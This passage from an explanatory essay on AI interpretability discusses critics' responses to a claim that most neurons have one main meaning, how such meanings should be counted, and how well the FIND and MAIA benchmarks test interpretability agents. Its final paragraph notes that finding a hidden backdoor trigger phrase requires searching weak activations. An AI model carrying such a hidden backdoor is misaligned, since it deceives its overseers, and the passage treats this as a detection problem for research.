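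Several researchers criticised Cammarata's essay in the press. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that experts in South Africa considered the findings unverified.

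All of these comments came before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements on 10 November and before both posts by Shone and Dunlap. The complaint about missing evidence is therefore weaker than it was in October, at least for strong activations. The other complaint, that clean neurons would not solve the main problems, still applies.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models, according to the summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. This doesn't necessarily conflict with 90% of poles having one main job, because the two figures measure different kinds of understanding. Knowing that a neuron detects the Titanic doesn't explain why the model needs it in a particular answer, or how it combines with the thousands of others active at the same time. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much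 combinations of neurons matter, and has said that some readers took the claims too far.

### What counts as one meaning?

Much of the dispute is about how to count a neuron's meanings. The neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has three meanings if every distinct trigger counts, and one if related triggers count together. Cammarata counts related triggers together, so the high share of clean poles partly follows from the definition, although a pole that responds to an arbitrary mixture would still not count as clean. Even if the three triggers count as one meaning, an agent that had to predict every activation would need to include all three in its description.

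If related triggers count as one concept, FIND's single-concept functions are a reasonable model of a neuron's pole, while its "A or B" functions, which join two unrelated concepts at random, would imitate a rare kind of neuron. The single-concept functions even have something like weak offshoots, such as the road transport function's response to "bicycle". They mainly lack offshoots that follow something other than meaning, such as spelling. Researchers could plant a chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" and check whether an agent finds every link.

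If everything that triggers a neuron counts, planted functions with a single concept are too easy a test, and joined units with several unequal meanings are a better one. The same is true if the connections between offshoots are of a kind that people can find between almost any two concepts.

Judging how mixed a neuron is by its outputs instead of its inputs creates a bigger problem for both benchmarks. The "John" neuron has one effect on the output, but in FIND it would be a function for "password cracking or the Gospels", and an agent would have to find both halves without any sign of what connects them. Planted units in FIND and MAIA only return an activation, which nothing later in a network uses, so an agent has no downstream effect to study. A fairer test would put the planted unit inside a small language model, have it make certain words more likely, and let the agent observe both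 what activates the unit and how it changes the output, as DAFI does with SAE features.

Strong activations appear to be enough to explain what a model usually does, so a benchmark with one clear concept per pole would be a fair test of an agent for that purpose. But to rule out a hidden function, such as a response to a phrase planted as a backdoor, an agent has to search inputs where the neuron usually activates weakly or not at all. Success on a function with one strong concept is no evidence that the agent can do this.
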